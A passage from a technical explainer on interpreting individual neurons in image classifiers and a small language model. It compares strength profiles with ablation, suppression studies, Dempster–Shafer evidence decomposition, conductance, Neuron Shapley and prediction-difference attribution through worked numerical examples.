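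They also proved a more general limit. Even if we know which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, we can't reliably predict whether its activation on another input is closer to the highest or the lowest. We can predict this only if we make strong assumptions about the neuron, for example that its activation is a straight-line function of a single number.

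We can see why by inventing a second neuron that has an activation of 2 on the same image of a 3 as the original neuron, 0 on the other 3, 1.9 on both 8s, and 0 on the rest of the eight images. The two neurons have the same top image, but the second neuron's strength is 0.59 for the digit 8 and only 0.19 for 3, whereas the original neuron's strengths are −0.36 and 0.61. A profile doesn't determine a neuron's activations either, since many lists of activations give the same strengths, but every image contributes to the profile.

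Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods. A strength profile could provide part of the confirmation. If the pictures suggest that a neuron responds to slanted strokes, we can label the images by slant and compute a strength for the new label.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its highest activations

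Even if we interpret a neuron's top images correctly, they may account for little of what it does. To measure this, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set one ResNet-50 channel at a time to zero (ablation) and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They averaged the two changes for each image, took the absolute value, and calculated how much of the total came from the images with the highest activations.

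One automated labelling method uses only the top 15 images, which accounted for 0.26% of a channel's effect on average. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%. Each of these 100 images had more than seven times the average effect, but there were too few to make up a large share of the total. The effect was more concentrated in later layers, where the top tenth of images supplied 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

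Ignoring the sign lets many tiny changes in both directions add to the total, which may exaggerate the importance of low activations. But some neurons clearly respond to different things at different activation levels. One neuron in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so the images that activate it most would not reveal its response to the animals.

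Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts that predicts its activation over the whole range. If every image had exactly one label, the best weight for each label would be its average activation. For the eight images, the weights would be 1.5 for the digit 3, 0.75 for 5, 0.25 for 8 and 0 for 1. Unlike strengths, these weights don't compare a label with the rest or give extra emphasis to high activations.

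Strengths use every image, but the average of e^*x* gives the top images extra weight. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed, we can calculate what share of the total of e^*x* comes from a given fraction of images:

share = Φ(standard deviation − *z*)

where Φ is the normal probability function used earlier for the AUC and *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction begins. The following table compares these shares with Oikarinen and Weng's results.

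| Images with the highest activations | Share of causal effect in ResNet-50 | Share of e^*x*, standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3% | 19% | 55% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 6% | 15% | 48% | 83% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 22% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

The formula spreads its weight over the images much as the causal effect does when the standard deviation is between 0.5 and 1. At a standard deviation of 3, half of the total weight comes from 0.2% of the images, and the profile has much the same weakness as a selection of top images.

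At least one neuron in the digit classifier is close to this extreme. It has a strength of 2.36 for the digit 3, and if the ten digits are equally common, it raises the probability of a 3 from 10% to about 93%. This probability is also the 3s' share of the total e^*x*, so a tenth of the images account for about 93% of it.

The other nine digits share the remaining 7%. Each makes up 10% of the images, so all nine have negative strengths, however the neuron responds to them. If its activations are much higher on 5s than on 1s, the strength for 5 will only be less negative than the strength for 1.

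### Neurons that respond to absence

A negative strength may seem to show that something in a digit's images suppresses the neuron. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies suppression directly. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can encode absence simply by combining a negative connection from neurons that detect the concept with something that keeps the activation up when the concept is missing, such as another concept or a positive bias.

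For example, a neuron in the digit classifier could respond to the curves on the right of a 3 but be suppressed by curves on the left that would turn the 3 into an 8. Ordinary activation maximisation would show the curves on the right, but not that the empty space on the left matters.

Hesse and colleagues also look for inputs that make the activation as low as possible. They use the value before the activation function because a ReLU turns all negative sums into zero, which hides the difference between a suppressed neuron and one that has nothing to respond to.

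The experiment used three ImageNet classifiers: VGG19, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For each channel or neuron in the final layer before classification, a small patch was pasted into a random corner of the 100 images with the highest activations. The patch was either random or taken from the parts of images with the lowest activations for that channel.

| Model | Average activation without a patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch |
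|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. We should expect some decrease, since the experiment selects patches for their low activations and then averages over the image. The definition is also broad, because almost any neuron with negative incoming weights will have some pattern that lowers its activation. The results show that the patches keep their effect in new images and that this effect can be large, but they don't establish that each channel's function is to detect the absence of an object.

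In several of the channels that Hesse and colleagues examined more closely, the suppressing patterns came from classes similar to the one the channel supports. For example, one channel that supports "Border Collie" responds to features of that breed and is suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another dog breed. This would help to separate classes that share most of their features.

Suppression can also change the network's predictions. Hesse and colleagues took correctly classified images and pasted in eight patches that suppress the most important channel for each image. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one class may also contain evidence for another. When they prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, the figure fell to 8.2%, compared with 3.5% for random patches, so suppression alone still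 had an effect, but a much smaller one.

A negative strength captures only part of this. The neuron in the eight-image example has a strength of −0.52 for the digit 1 because it is silent on both 1s. The strength would be the same whether the sums on the 1s were −0.1 before the ReLU, which would make the neuron only just silent, or −3, which would mean something was suppressing it strongly. If the other six images have the same values before the ReLU as after it, the strength computed before the ReLU would be −0.57 in the first case and −2.02 in the second.

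Even before the ReLU, the average of e^*x* can hide suppression that affects only some of a label's images, because the exponential gives the most weight to the images where suppression is weakest. If the sum is −3 on one of the 1s and 0 on the other, the strength is −0.85, much closer to the result without suppression than to −2.02.

A negative strength also comes from comparing different images, whereas Hesse and colleagues' definition requires changing a single image. The neuron that responds to the curves of a 3 may have a negative strength for 1 simply because a 1 has no curves, and a negative strength for 8 because the extra curves on the left suppress it. To tell these cases apart, we could add the left-hand curves of an 8 to some images of a 3 and the vertical stroke of a 1 to other images of a 3, and see which addition lowers the activation.

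## Comparison with attribution methods and output weights

A neuron's strength profile and its most activating images stay the same whatever later layers do with its output. Hornischer and Leitgeb want an interpretation to reflect how neurons interact through their weights, and they point out that a neuron's reasons vector follows from the vectors of the preceding layer and the weights in between. But this covers only the weights leading into the neuron. Attribution methods start from an output of the network, such as the logit for the label 3, and divide it among the neurons that produced it.

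### Contributions to a logit

The division is easiest in the last hidden layer, where a neuron's contribution to a logit is its activation times its outgoing weight.

Suppose a classifier for the digits 3, 5, 8 and 1 contains the neuron from the eight-image example, with outgoing weights of 0.6 to the logit of 3, 0.4 to 5, −0.4 to 8 and −0.2 to 1. For the image of a 3 where its activation is 2, the neuron adds 1.2 to the logit of 3 and 0.8 to the logit of 5. The neuron's strength for 5 is slightly negative, but it raises the logit of 5 whenever it is active.

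Unlike strengths, these contributions don't change when we rescale a ReLU neuron. They have a different ambiguity, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we add 1 to all four outgoing weights, each image's four logits rise by the same amount, so its probabilities stay the same. But on the image with an activation of 2, the contribution to the logit of 8 changes from −0.8 to 1.2. The sign of a single contribution therefore doesn't show whether the neuron makes an 8 more or less probable.

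### Evidence for a class or against it

*Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2018) deals with this ambiguity by treating each neuron in the last hidden layer as a piece of evidence. In Dempster–Shafer theory, evidence can support a set of answers without dividing the support among them. If a witness who is 70% likely to be reliable says that a digit is a 3 or a 5, the set {3, 5} gets a mass of 0.7. The remaining 0.3 goes to the set of all digits and represents ignorance.

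If a piece of evidence gives a mass of *s* to one set and the rest to the set of all answers, its weight is

*w* = −log(1 − *s*), so that *s* = 1 − e^(−*w*)

The witness's weight is about 1.2. Weights of independent evidence for the same set add, so two such witnesses have a combined weight of 2.4 and a combined mass of 0.91. Turing's weight of evidence, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) uses to explain classifiers, is a different quantity, the log-likelihood ratio. A Dempster–Shafer weight is never negative, because evidence against a class counts as evidence for its complement, the set of all other classes.

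Denœux's decomposition has four steps:

1. For each neuron and class, multiply the activation by the outgoing weight and add a constant.
2. If the result is positive, treat it as a weight for the class. If it is negative, treat its size as a weight for the complement.
3. Turn each weight into a mass with the formula above.
4. Combine all the masses with Dempster's rule, which multiplies masses and assigns each product to the answers that the sets have in common. The rule discards products of sets with nothing in common and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

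The plausibility of a class is the total mass of all the sets that contain it. Denœux proves that if we divide the plausibilities by their sum, we get exactly the network's softmax probabilities. This holds for any classifier that applies softmax to weighted sums.

Many choices of constants lead to the same probabilities, so the decomposition needs a convention to make it unique. Denœux chooses the smallest weights that reproduce the network's probabilities, as measured by the sum of their squares over the training inputs. We can write his solution as

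weight of a neuron for *k* = centred outgoing weight × (activation − mean activation) + (centred mean logit of *k*) / *J*

where *J* is the number of neurons in the layer, and centring means subtracting the average over all classes. The formula is correct for the sum that Denœux minimises. However, he describes the aim as the least informative combined result, whereas this sum adds up the squares for each neuron before combining anything. Minimising the squares of the combined weights could give a different solution.

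The neuron in our example has a mean activation of 0.625, and its outgoing weights have an average of 0.1. If the four mean logits are equal, the last term is zero, and the neuron has these weights:

| Digit | Outgoing weight | Centred outgoing weight | Weight at an activation of 2 | Weight at an activation of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
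| 8 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.41 | 0.19 |

At an activation of 2, the neuron gives four pieces of evidence: "3" with a mass of 0.50, "5" with 0.34, "not 8" with 0.50 and "not 1" with 0.34. "3" and "5" contradict each other, so Dempster's rule discards the product of their masses, 0.17, and divides the remaining masses by 0.83. The combined masses are 40% for {3}, 20% for {5}, 7% for {3, 5}, 7% for {3, 5, 8}, 13% for {3, 5, 1} and 13% for all four digits. Normalizing the plausibilities gives probabilities of 43% for 3, 32% for 5, 11% for 8 and 14% for 1. The network would give the same probabilities if every other neuron had its mean activation.

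When the neuron is inactive, the product of its activation and any outgoing weight is zero, but in Denœux's decomposition its inactivity is still weak evidence for an 8 or a 1. An observer would infer the same, because the neuron is inactive on both 1s and one of the 8s.

Denœux also gives an example from a trained network with two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, that sorts points on a plane into three overlapping classes. When one of the ten neurons has a low activation, its mass goes to class 1, "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". When its activation is high, the mass goes to class 2, class 3 and "2 or 3". The neuron therefore separates class 1 from the other two but does little to separate those from each other. In the talk slides *A Fresh Look at some Machine Learning Techniques*, Denœux (2018) plots the masses of such a neuron for activations from 0 to 50. Over such a range, a neuron's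 strengths would depend almost entirely on its few highest activations, whereas Denœux's weights grow only in proportion to the activation.

Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which neurons in the same layer are not. The match with softmax still holds because it is algebraic. It is less clear that we should treat each neuron as a separate source of evidence. But the decomposition includes the outgoing weights, so it at least avoids the double counting that occurs when we add up reasons vectors.

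### Lack of evidence and conflicting evidence

A probability of 50% for each of two classes can mean either that there is no evidence or that strong evidence for one class cancels strong evidence for the other. Masses distinguish these cases. If the total weight is zero for both classes, all the mass is on the set of both. If the total weight is 3 for each, each class has a mass of 49% and 3% remains on the set of both. The degree of conflict, the share of mass that Dempster's rule discards, is then 0.90.

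Denœux demonstrates the distinction with a simple classifier that predicts heart attacks from age and LDL cholesterol, using data on 462 South African men. Age above about 50 and LDL above about 6.87 each count as evidence for a heart attack. The classifier gives a probability near 50% both to a man close to the two thresholds and to a young man with very high LDL, but only the young man has conflicting evidence. Denœux also tried a cautious rule that gives no answer when the masses do not clearly favour one class. It left 42.2% of cases undecided and misclassified 12.0% of all cases, compared with 31.4% for the ordinary rule. Random guesses in the undecided cases would have raised the error rate to 33.1%, so the rule mostly withheld answers where the classifier was little better than chance.

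However, the distinction between ignorance and conflict depends on the convention for setting the neurons' constants. Suppose two neurons both have a weight of zero for either class, which means complete ignorance. Adding 3 to one neuron's constant and subtracting 3 from the other's leaves the probabilities at 50% but raises the degree of conflict from zero to 0.90. Denœux's choice is reasonable because it treats a neuron at its mean activation as providing no new information, but other choices are consistent with the same network outputs.

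The masses may also give little information beyond the probabilities when the weights are large. *Introduction to the evclass package* (Denoeux, 2023) describes software that computes the masses from a trained network's last-layer weights and mean hidden activations. In its example, a network with five hidden neurons sorts glass samples into four classes. For each of the five samples with printed results, less than 0.1% of the mass is on sets of more than one class, so the masses are almost identical to the probabilities.

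Recent work applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) treats the features used to choose the next word as evidence, centres their weights in much the same way, and takes conflict among them as a sign that the model may be describing something not in the image. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures ignorance as well as conflict. Both combine many features to judge one answer, so their results don't show whether the weights of individual neurons are meaningful.

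### Conductance

In earlier layers, a neuron's effect on the output passes through other neurons, so there is no single outgoing weight to multiply by. A simple substitute is the gradient, which is how fast the output *F* changes as we change the neuron's activation *y*:

gradient times activation = *y* × ∂*F*/∂*y*

In the last hidden layer, a neuron's activation times the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation is exactly the neuron's contribution to the logit. In earlier layers, treating this product as the contribution assumes that the gradient would stay the same as the activation fell to zero.

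Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, show how this can fail. Suppose the output equals the neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the score, although the output depends entirely on this neuron. The score can also be too high. If the output is zero up to an activation of 1 and then rises by the same amount as the activation, an activation of 1.1 gives an output of 0.1 but a score of 1.1. (These are corrected versions of their examples. The formula they print for levelling off uses a maximum where it needs a minimum, and their input for the other example lies just below the threshold, where the gradient is zero.)

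Their alternative, conductance, follows the neuron along a path. We choose a baseline input, such as a black image, and change it gradually into the image we want to explain. At each small step, we multiply the change in the neuron's activation by the current gradient, and then we add up the products:

conductance = ∫ (∂*F*/∂*y*) · (d*y*/dα) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

where α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the image. In the two examples, conductance gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.1. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output on the image and on the baseline, a property called completeness.

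Dhamdhere and colleagues had trouble computing conductance for large networks. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is equivalent to an existing method, path integrated gradients, applied to the hidden layer, so standard software can compute it. They found that DeepLIFT, an older method, is faster and performs well but lacks some of conductance's theoretical properties.

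In the last hidden layer, conductance is the outgoing weight times the difference between the activation on the image and on the baseline. The table below shows how much the choice of reference point matters for the eight-image neuron. Its outgoing weight to the logit of 3 is 0.6, and we assume its activation on a black image is 0.5.

| Activation | Contribution compared with zero | Compared with a black image | Compared with the mean activation |
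|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.38 |

At an activation of 0.5, the neuron can seem to support a 3, oppose it, or have no effect. Strengths avoid this problem because any constant cancels out.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and method, they took the ten convolutional filters with the highest scores and compared the scores with how far the predicted class's logit fell when they removed each filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and only 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The low correlation for activation suggests that a neuron's activation on one image may be a poor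 guide to its importance, although a strength compares activations across many images.

They also averaged the scores over the images of a class and trained new classifiers on the selected filters alone. With five filters, these classifiers distinguished five classes with an average accuracy of 69% when they selected the filters by conductance, 57% by gradient times activation and 47% by activation. Filters that contribute to a class in this network therefore also tend to be informative about it.

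*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) attributes a neuron's activation, rather than the network's output, to neurons in the preceding layer. It uses integrated gradients on the image patches that activate the neuron most. It then groups patches that the network represents similarly and computes a separate score for each group. For example, if a neuron responds to both wheels and faces, this can show which earlier neurons produce each response. A strength profile can separate the two responses only if the labels distinguish wheels from faces. But NeurFlow uses only the top patches, so it misses lower activations, as do other methods that rely on top patches.

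### Neuron Shapley

Conductance explains one output on one image. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead measure how much each neuron contributes to a network's overall performance, such as its accuracy. They borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a way to share a group's winnings fairly among the players:

value of neuron *i* = (1/*n*) · sum over *S* of [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

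Here *n* is the number of neurons, *S* runs over all sets of neurons that leave out *i*, |*S*| is the size of *S*, *C* is the number of possible sets of that size, and *V*(*S*) is the performance when only the neurons in *S* work normally. Ghorbani and Zou switch off the others by fixing them at their mean activations. Equivalently, we could switch the neurons on one at a time, record how much performance changes when we switch on neuron *i*, and average over all possible orders.

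This is the only formula that gives zero to neurons that never matter, gives equal values to interchangeable neurons, and, when we add two performance measures, gives each neuron the sum of its values under the two. The values sum to the full network's improvement over a network with every neuron switched off, which might still score 10% on ten digits by always giving the same answer. Ghorbani and Zou write, less precisely, that the values sum to the full network's performance.

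The exact calculation is impossible for a large network, so they sample random orders and concentrate on the neurons that could be among the most important. They applied this to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. It is striking that the network depends on so few filters, although choosing neurons by their effect on performance is likely to do well on such a test.

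### Changes in log odds

Prediction difference analysis is expressed in the same units as evidence. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, extend a method that asks how a network's answer would change if part of the input were unknown:

score = log₂(odds of the class) − log₂(odds of the class with the part unknown)

A score of 1 means the part doubles the odds of the class, and a negative score means it counts against the class. To make a part unknown, the method replaces it with other values it could have had and averages the network's probabilities. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face was evidence for "cockatoo", while parts of its body were evidence against that label, probably because they supported "white wolf".

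Zintgraf and colleagues mostly use the method to show which parts of an image activate a hidden neuron, but their formula also covers a hidden neuron's effect on later neurons. If a later neuron's value is not a probability, they use a plain difference instead of log odds.

The score depends on how the replacement values are chosen. The simplest option is to draw them from the whole dataset, but Zintgraf and colleagues prefer values that are likely given the rest of the image. If the network's probabilities are correct and the replacement values have the right conditional distribution, then by Bayes' theorem the score equals the part's weight of evidence, in Turing's sense, given everything else. Applied to neurons, this method has the opposite effect from adding reasons vectors, because two exact copies of a neuron fully predict each other and so both score zero.

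The results also depend on whether we explain a logit or a probability. For a picture of an elephant, the logits of three subspecies depended on similar parts of the picture, which showed features that all elephants have, but the probabilities depended on the ears, which distinguish the subspecies.

### Three neurons on which the methods disagree

The following invented neurons all have positive strengths for the digit 3, but their roles in the network are very different.

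**A disconnected neuron.** Suppose the eight-image neuron has outgoing weights of zero. Its strength for 3 is still 0.61, but its contributions, conductance, Shapley value and prediction difference are all zero. Denœux's decomposition wrongly gives the neuron some weight if the mean logits differ between classes, because it divides the difference equally among all the neurons in the layer. With 128 neurons, its share is less than 1%.

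**A correcting neuron.** Suppose a network only has to tell 3s from other digits, a tenth of the images show a 3, and the strokes in each image have a thickness of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The main neuron's activation is the thickness, plus 2 if the image shows a 3. The correcting neuron's activation is the thickness, plus 1 if the image shows a 3. The network computes

log odds of a 3 = main neuron − correcting neuron − 0.5

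The thickness cancels, and the network makes no mistakes. The correcting neuron is more active on 3s than on other digits and has a strength of exactly 0.5 for 3, but its outgoing weight is −1.

Both signs are right. On its own, a high activation in the correcting neuron is evidence for a 3. But if the main neuron's activation is known to be 2, the image shows either a thin 3 or another digit in thick strokes. The correcting neuron's activation is 1 for the thin 3 and 2 for the other digit, so in this case a lower activation is evidence for a 3.

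Suppose a classifier for the digits 3, 5, 8 and 1 has a gap neuron, which responds to the gap on the lower left of a 3 or a 5, and a curve neuron, which responds to the curve on the upper right of a 3 or an 8. Each has an activation of 1 or 0. A later neuron adds the two activations, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU, and its outgoing weight to the logit of 3 is 2. It therefore adds 1 to that logit on a 3 and 0 on every other digit. The gap neuron has a strength of 0.27 for both 3 and 5, but it has no effect on the answer when the image is a 5, because the curve neuron is inactive.

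| Score | Disconnected neuron on a 3 | Correcting neuron on a thin 3 | Gap neuron on a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength for 3, over the dataset | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Conductance, if the neuron is inactive on the baseline | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron Shapley | 0 | 0, for accuracy over the dataset | 0.5, for the logit of 3 |
| Prediction difference | 0 | 1.3 bits | 0.67 bits |

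The correcting neuron has a Shapley value of zero, even though fixing it at its mean reduces the accuracy from 100% to 70%. If the main neuron is already switched off, switching off the correcting neuron as well raises the accuracy from 60% to 90%, because the network then always answers "not a 3". The two effects cancel in the Shapley value, so a value of zero doesn't mean that we can safely remove a neuron. Prediction difference gives the correcting neuron a positive score on a thin 3, where its activation is lower than we would expect from the main neuron's activation.

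Gradient times activation gives the gap neuron and the curve neuron 2 each, although the logit they produce together is only 1. Conductance divides the logit equally between them if their activations rise together as the image fades in. If the curve neuron became fully active before the gap neuron started to respond, conductance would give the gap neuron all the credit.

Correcting neurons closely resemble what statisticians call suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses classifiers with two inputs, one containing the signal plus a distraction and the other only the distraction. The best classifier gives the second input a substantial weight to subtract the distraction, even though this input alone carries no information about the class. If our correcting neuron responded only to thickness, its strength would be zero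 for every digit.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that we should call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises many attribution methods by this standard, because in a linear model they reduce to the model's weights. This is a good objection to using attribution to learn about handwriting. But for someone who wants to know how the network works, it would be a worse mistake to leave out a neuron that the network needs to cancel the thickness.

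### How far we can trust attributions

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a test for methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. The test replaces the weights of some or all layers with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation cannot reflect what those layers have learned. A strength profile would fail this test for every layer after the neuron, because randomising those layers leaves the neuron's activations unchanged.

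The results of such tests also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Two common gradient methods, plain and guided backpropagation, both highlighted that object and passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

A more fundamental limit applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when inputs do not interact, each gets the score it would have on its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for even moderately flexible models, scores from methods with both properties are not guaranteed to predict the model's response to a changed input better than guessing, unless we make strong further assumptions. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most common methods.

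For example, the neuron whose effect levels off at 1 has a conductance of 1 at an activation of 2, but reducing the activation to 1.5 does not change its effect. We can avoid this problem in the last hidden layer by using the outgoing weight, which determines exactly how any change in activation would affect the logit.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies on the first, and another can produce an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it is not stable. Averaging the scores over many models makes them more stable but leaves the correlated features unranked against each other. The proof is four lines long and has been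 checked with the proof assistant Lean.

The theorem is about input features, which stay the same when we retrain a model. A hidden neuron in one network has no fixed counterpart in another, so we can't average neurons' scores or strength profiles across networks without first matching the neurons.

### Which question each method answers

| Score | Question | One input or many? | Point of comparison |
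|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the neuron more active on this label than on the others? | Many | Inputs with other labels |
| Activation times outgoing weight | How much does the neuron add to this logit? | One | An activation of zero |
| Denœux's weights | Which classes does the neuron favour or oppose on this input? | One, with means from many | The neuron's mean activation |
| Conductance | How much of the change in the output passes through the neuron? | One | A baseline input |
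| Neuron Shapley | How much does the neuron add to performance, averaged over which others are working? | Many | The neuron's mean activation |
| Prediction difference | How much would the odds change if the activation were unknown? | One | Other values the neuron could have had |

In the last hidden layer, we can combine a neuron's response to a label with its effect on the output. We multiply the difference between its mean activations on 3s and on other digits by its outgoing weight to the logit of 3, which gives its average contribution to separating 3s from other digits. This contribution is 1.17 × 0.6 = 0.70 for the eight-image neuron, −1 for the correcting neuron, and zero for any disconnected neuron. When activations are small, a neuron's strength is roughly half the difference in means, so multiplying twice the strength by the outgoing weight gives a similar result.

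## What the profiles show about layers and representations

Hornischer and Leitgeb computed strengths for the digit 3 for every neuron in the digit classifier, from the pixels to the ten outputs. The strengths are fairly low in the early layers, while some neurons in the later layers have strongly positive or strongly negative values. They attribute this to the well-known hierarchy of convolutional networks, in which early layers respond to simple shapes and later layers to more abstract features.

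This explanation is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the formula. A neuron's strength cannot exceed half the range of its activations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every input neuron's strength must lie within ±0.5. If the absolute values of the nine weights in a first-layer convolutional filter add up to 2, its strength must lie within ±1. Later neurons combine many more inputs, so their activations can vary more widely.

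For example, suppose a pixel has ink on 70% of the 3s and on 30% of the other images. If its value is 1 with ink and 0 without, its strength for 3 is 0.19. A later neuron that outputs 6 when this pixel has ink and 0 otherwise contains the same information. Both have an AUC of 0.70, but the later neuron's strength for 3 is 0.42.

The hidden neurons with high strengths for the digit 3 differed between the three networks that Hornischer and Leitgeb trained. We should expect this because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so the fifth one need not have the same role in every network. The output neurons have fixed roles because the training labels determine which digit each one must score.

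### What the output neurons tell us

Each output neuron has a high strength for its own digit and strongly negative strengths for the other nine. We hope to see this pattern, but almost any accurate classifier would show it.

Hornischer and Leitgeb do not specify whether they record the outputs before or after the final log-softmax. If they record them after it, an output neuron's activation *x* is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives a digit, so e^*x* is the probability itself. The formula then becomes

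strength of output *d* for digit *d* = ½ log (mean probability of *d* on images of *d* / mean probability of *d* on other images)

With mean probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001, the strength is about 3.4. If the network gives the correct digit an average probability of *p* and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, the formula simplifies to

strength = ½ log (9*p* / (1 − *p*))

The strength is 2.2 for *p* = 0.9, 3.4 for 0.99 and 4.6 for 0.999, so it largely measures the network's accuracy. A classifier that recognised the digits from an accidental mark in the corner of each image would have equally good output profiles.

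The formula also explains why strengths were higher when Hornischer and Leitgeb used training images, on which networks are usually more confident. For output neurons, raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.9999 would increase the strength from 3.4 to 5.7.

They also found that the negative output strengths varied in size between the three networks more than the rest of the pattern did. These strengths depend on very small probabilities. Suppose the output for 3 has a mean probability of 0.99 on 3s and 0.0001 on every other digit. Its strength for 5 is then −3.5. If the network misclassifies one of 100 images of a 5 and gives 3 a probability of 0.9, the strength for 5 changes to about −1.3.

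If the recorded activations are logits, this calculation does not apply, and the strengths depend on the size of the logits as well as the probabilities. High accuracy still makes the same general pattern likely, because the logit for 3 must usually be the highest of the ten when the digit is a 3 and lower than at least one other logit when it is not.

### Updating one layer at a time

Hornischer and Leitgeb also use the summed reasons vectors to update on one whole layer at a time. They start with equal probabilities for 1,024 test images and update them on the sum for the input layer. The updated probabilities are then the prior for the first convolutional layer, and so on up to the output. They report that updating on the input layer already makes some images more probable than others, although the digits are about equally common, and that later layers amplify this bias.

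In the input layer, the update is biased towards digits drawn with more ink, because an image's value in the sum is the total of its pixel values.

In later layers, small differences in average activation become large when summed over many neurons. If the average activation of the 21,632 neurons in the first convolutional layer is 0.001 higher on one image than on another, the sum is 21.6 higher, which multiplies the odds of the first image against the second by about 2.5 billion.

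The last update can even favour the images the network is least certain about. Suppose the network gives one image a 99.9% probability of being a particular digit and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, and gives another image 10% for each digit. After log-softmax, the ten outputs add up to about −82 for the first image and −23 for the second. The output layer therefore multiplies the odds of the second image against the first by about e^59. If the outputs are logits, their sum is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all ten doesn't change the probabilities.

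The experiment shows which of the 1,024 images produce the most activity in total, but not how the network gradually reaches a decision about one image.

### Do images of the same digit form clusters?

Another experiment compares images instead of neurons. We can arrange the activations in a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Each column is a neuron's reasons vector, and Hornischer and Leitgeb call each row an image's "reasons-character". They consider two images internally similar if their rows are close together, and they call a network's reasons correct if internally similar images typically have the same label.

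To test this, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the rows vary most, to reduce the rows for 4,096 test images to two numbers each. They plotted each image as a point coloured by its digit. The points formed clear single-coloured clusters for the hidden layer's 128 neurons, but not for the first convolutional layer. t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring points together, showed more single-coloured clusters for the convolutional layer than PCA did, but these were still much messier than the hidden layer's.

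The result for the hidden layer partly follows from the network's accuracy. Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden activations plus a constant, so a network that labels more than 99% of images correctly must already have separated the digits in that layer. Neat clusters in two dimensions are therefore unsurprising, though not guaranteed.

The plots are also a weak test of the definition, which concerns images that are close together in the full table. They show only two PCA directions, which may leave out most of the variation across the thousands of neurons in the convolutional layer. An image's neighbours in the full table could therefore share its label even if the colours mix in the plot. Hornischer and Leitgeb judge the plots by eye. A more direct test would be the share of images whose nearest neighbour in the full table has the same digit.

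The experiment does not use strengths, so its result would be the same if the reasons method had a different formula. It is evidence about how the network represents digits, not about whether strength profiles describe its neurons well.

### Film reviews in a language model

Hornischer and Leitgeb also applied the method to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The model keeps a list of 896 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each of its 24 layers adds its output to this list. The running total is called the residual stream. Each of its 896 coordinates counts as a separate neuron at each layer, which makes 21,504 neurons.

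They calculated the profiles as follows:

1. They took 1,024 sentences from SST2, a collection of excerpts from film reviews.
2. They put each sentence into a prompt that first shows two reviews with their sentiment and then asks for the sentiment of the new one.
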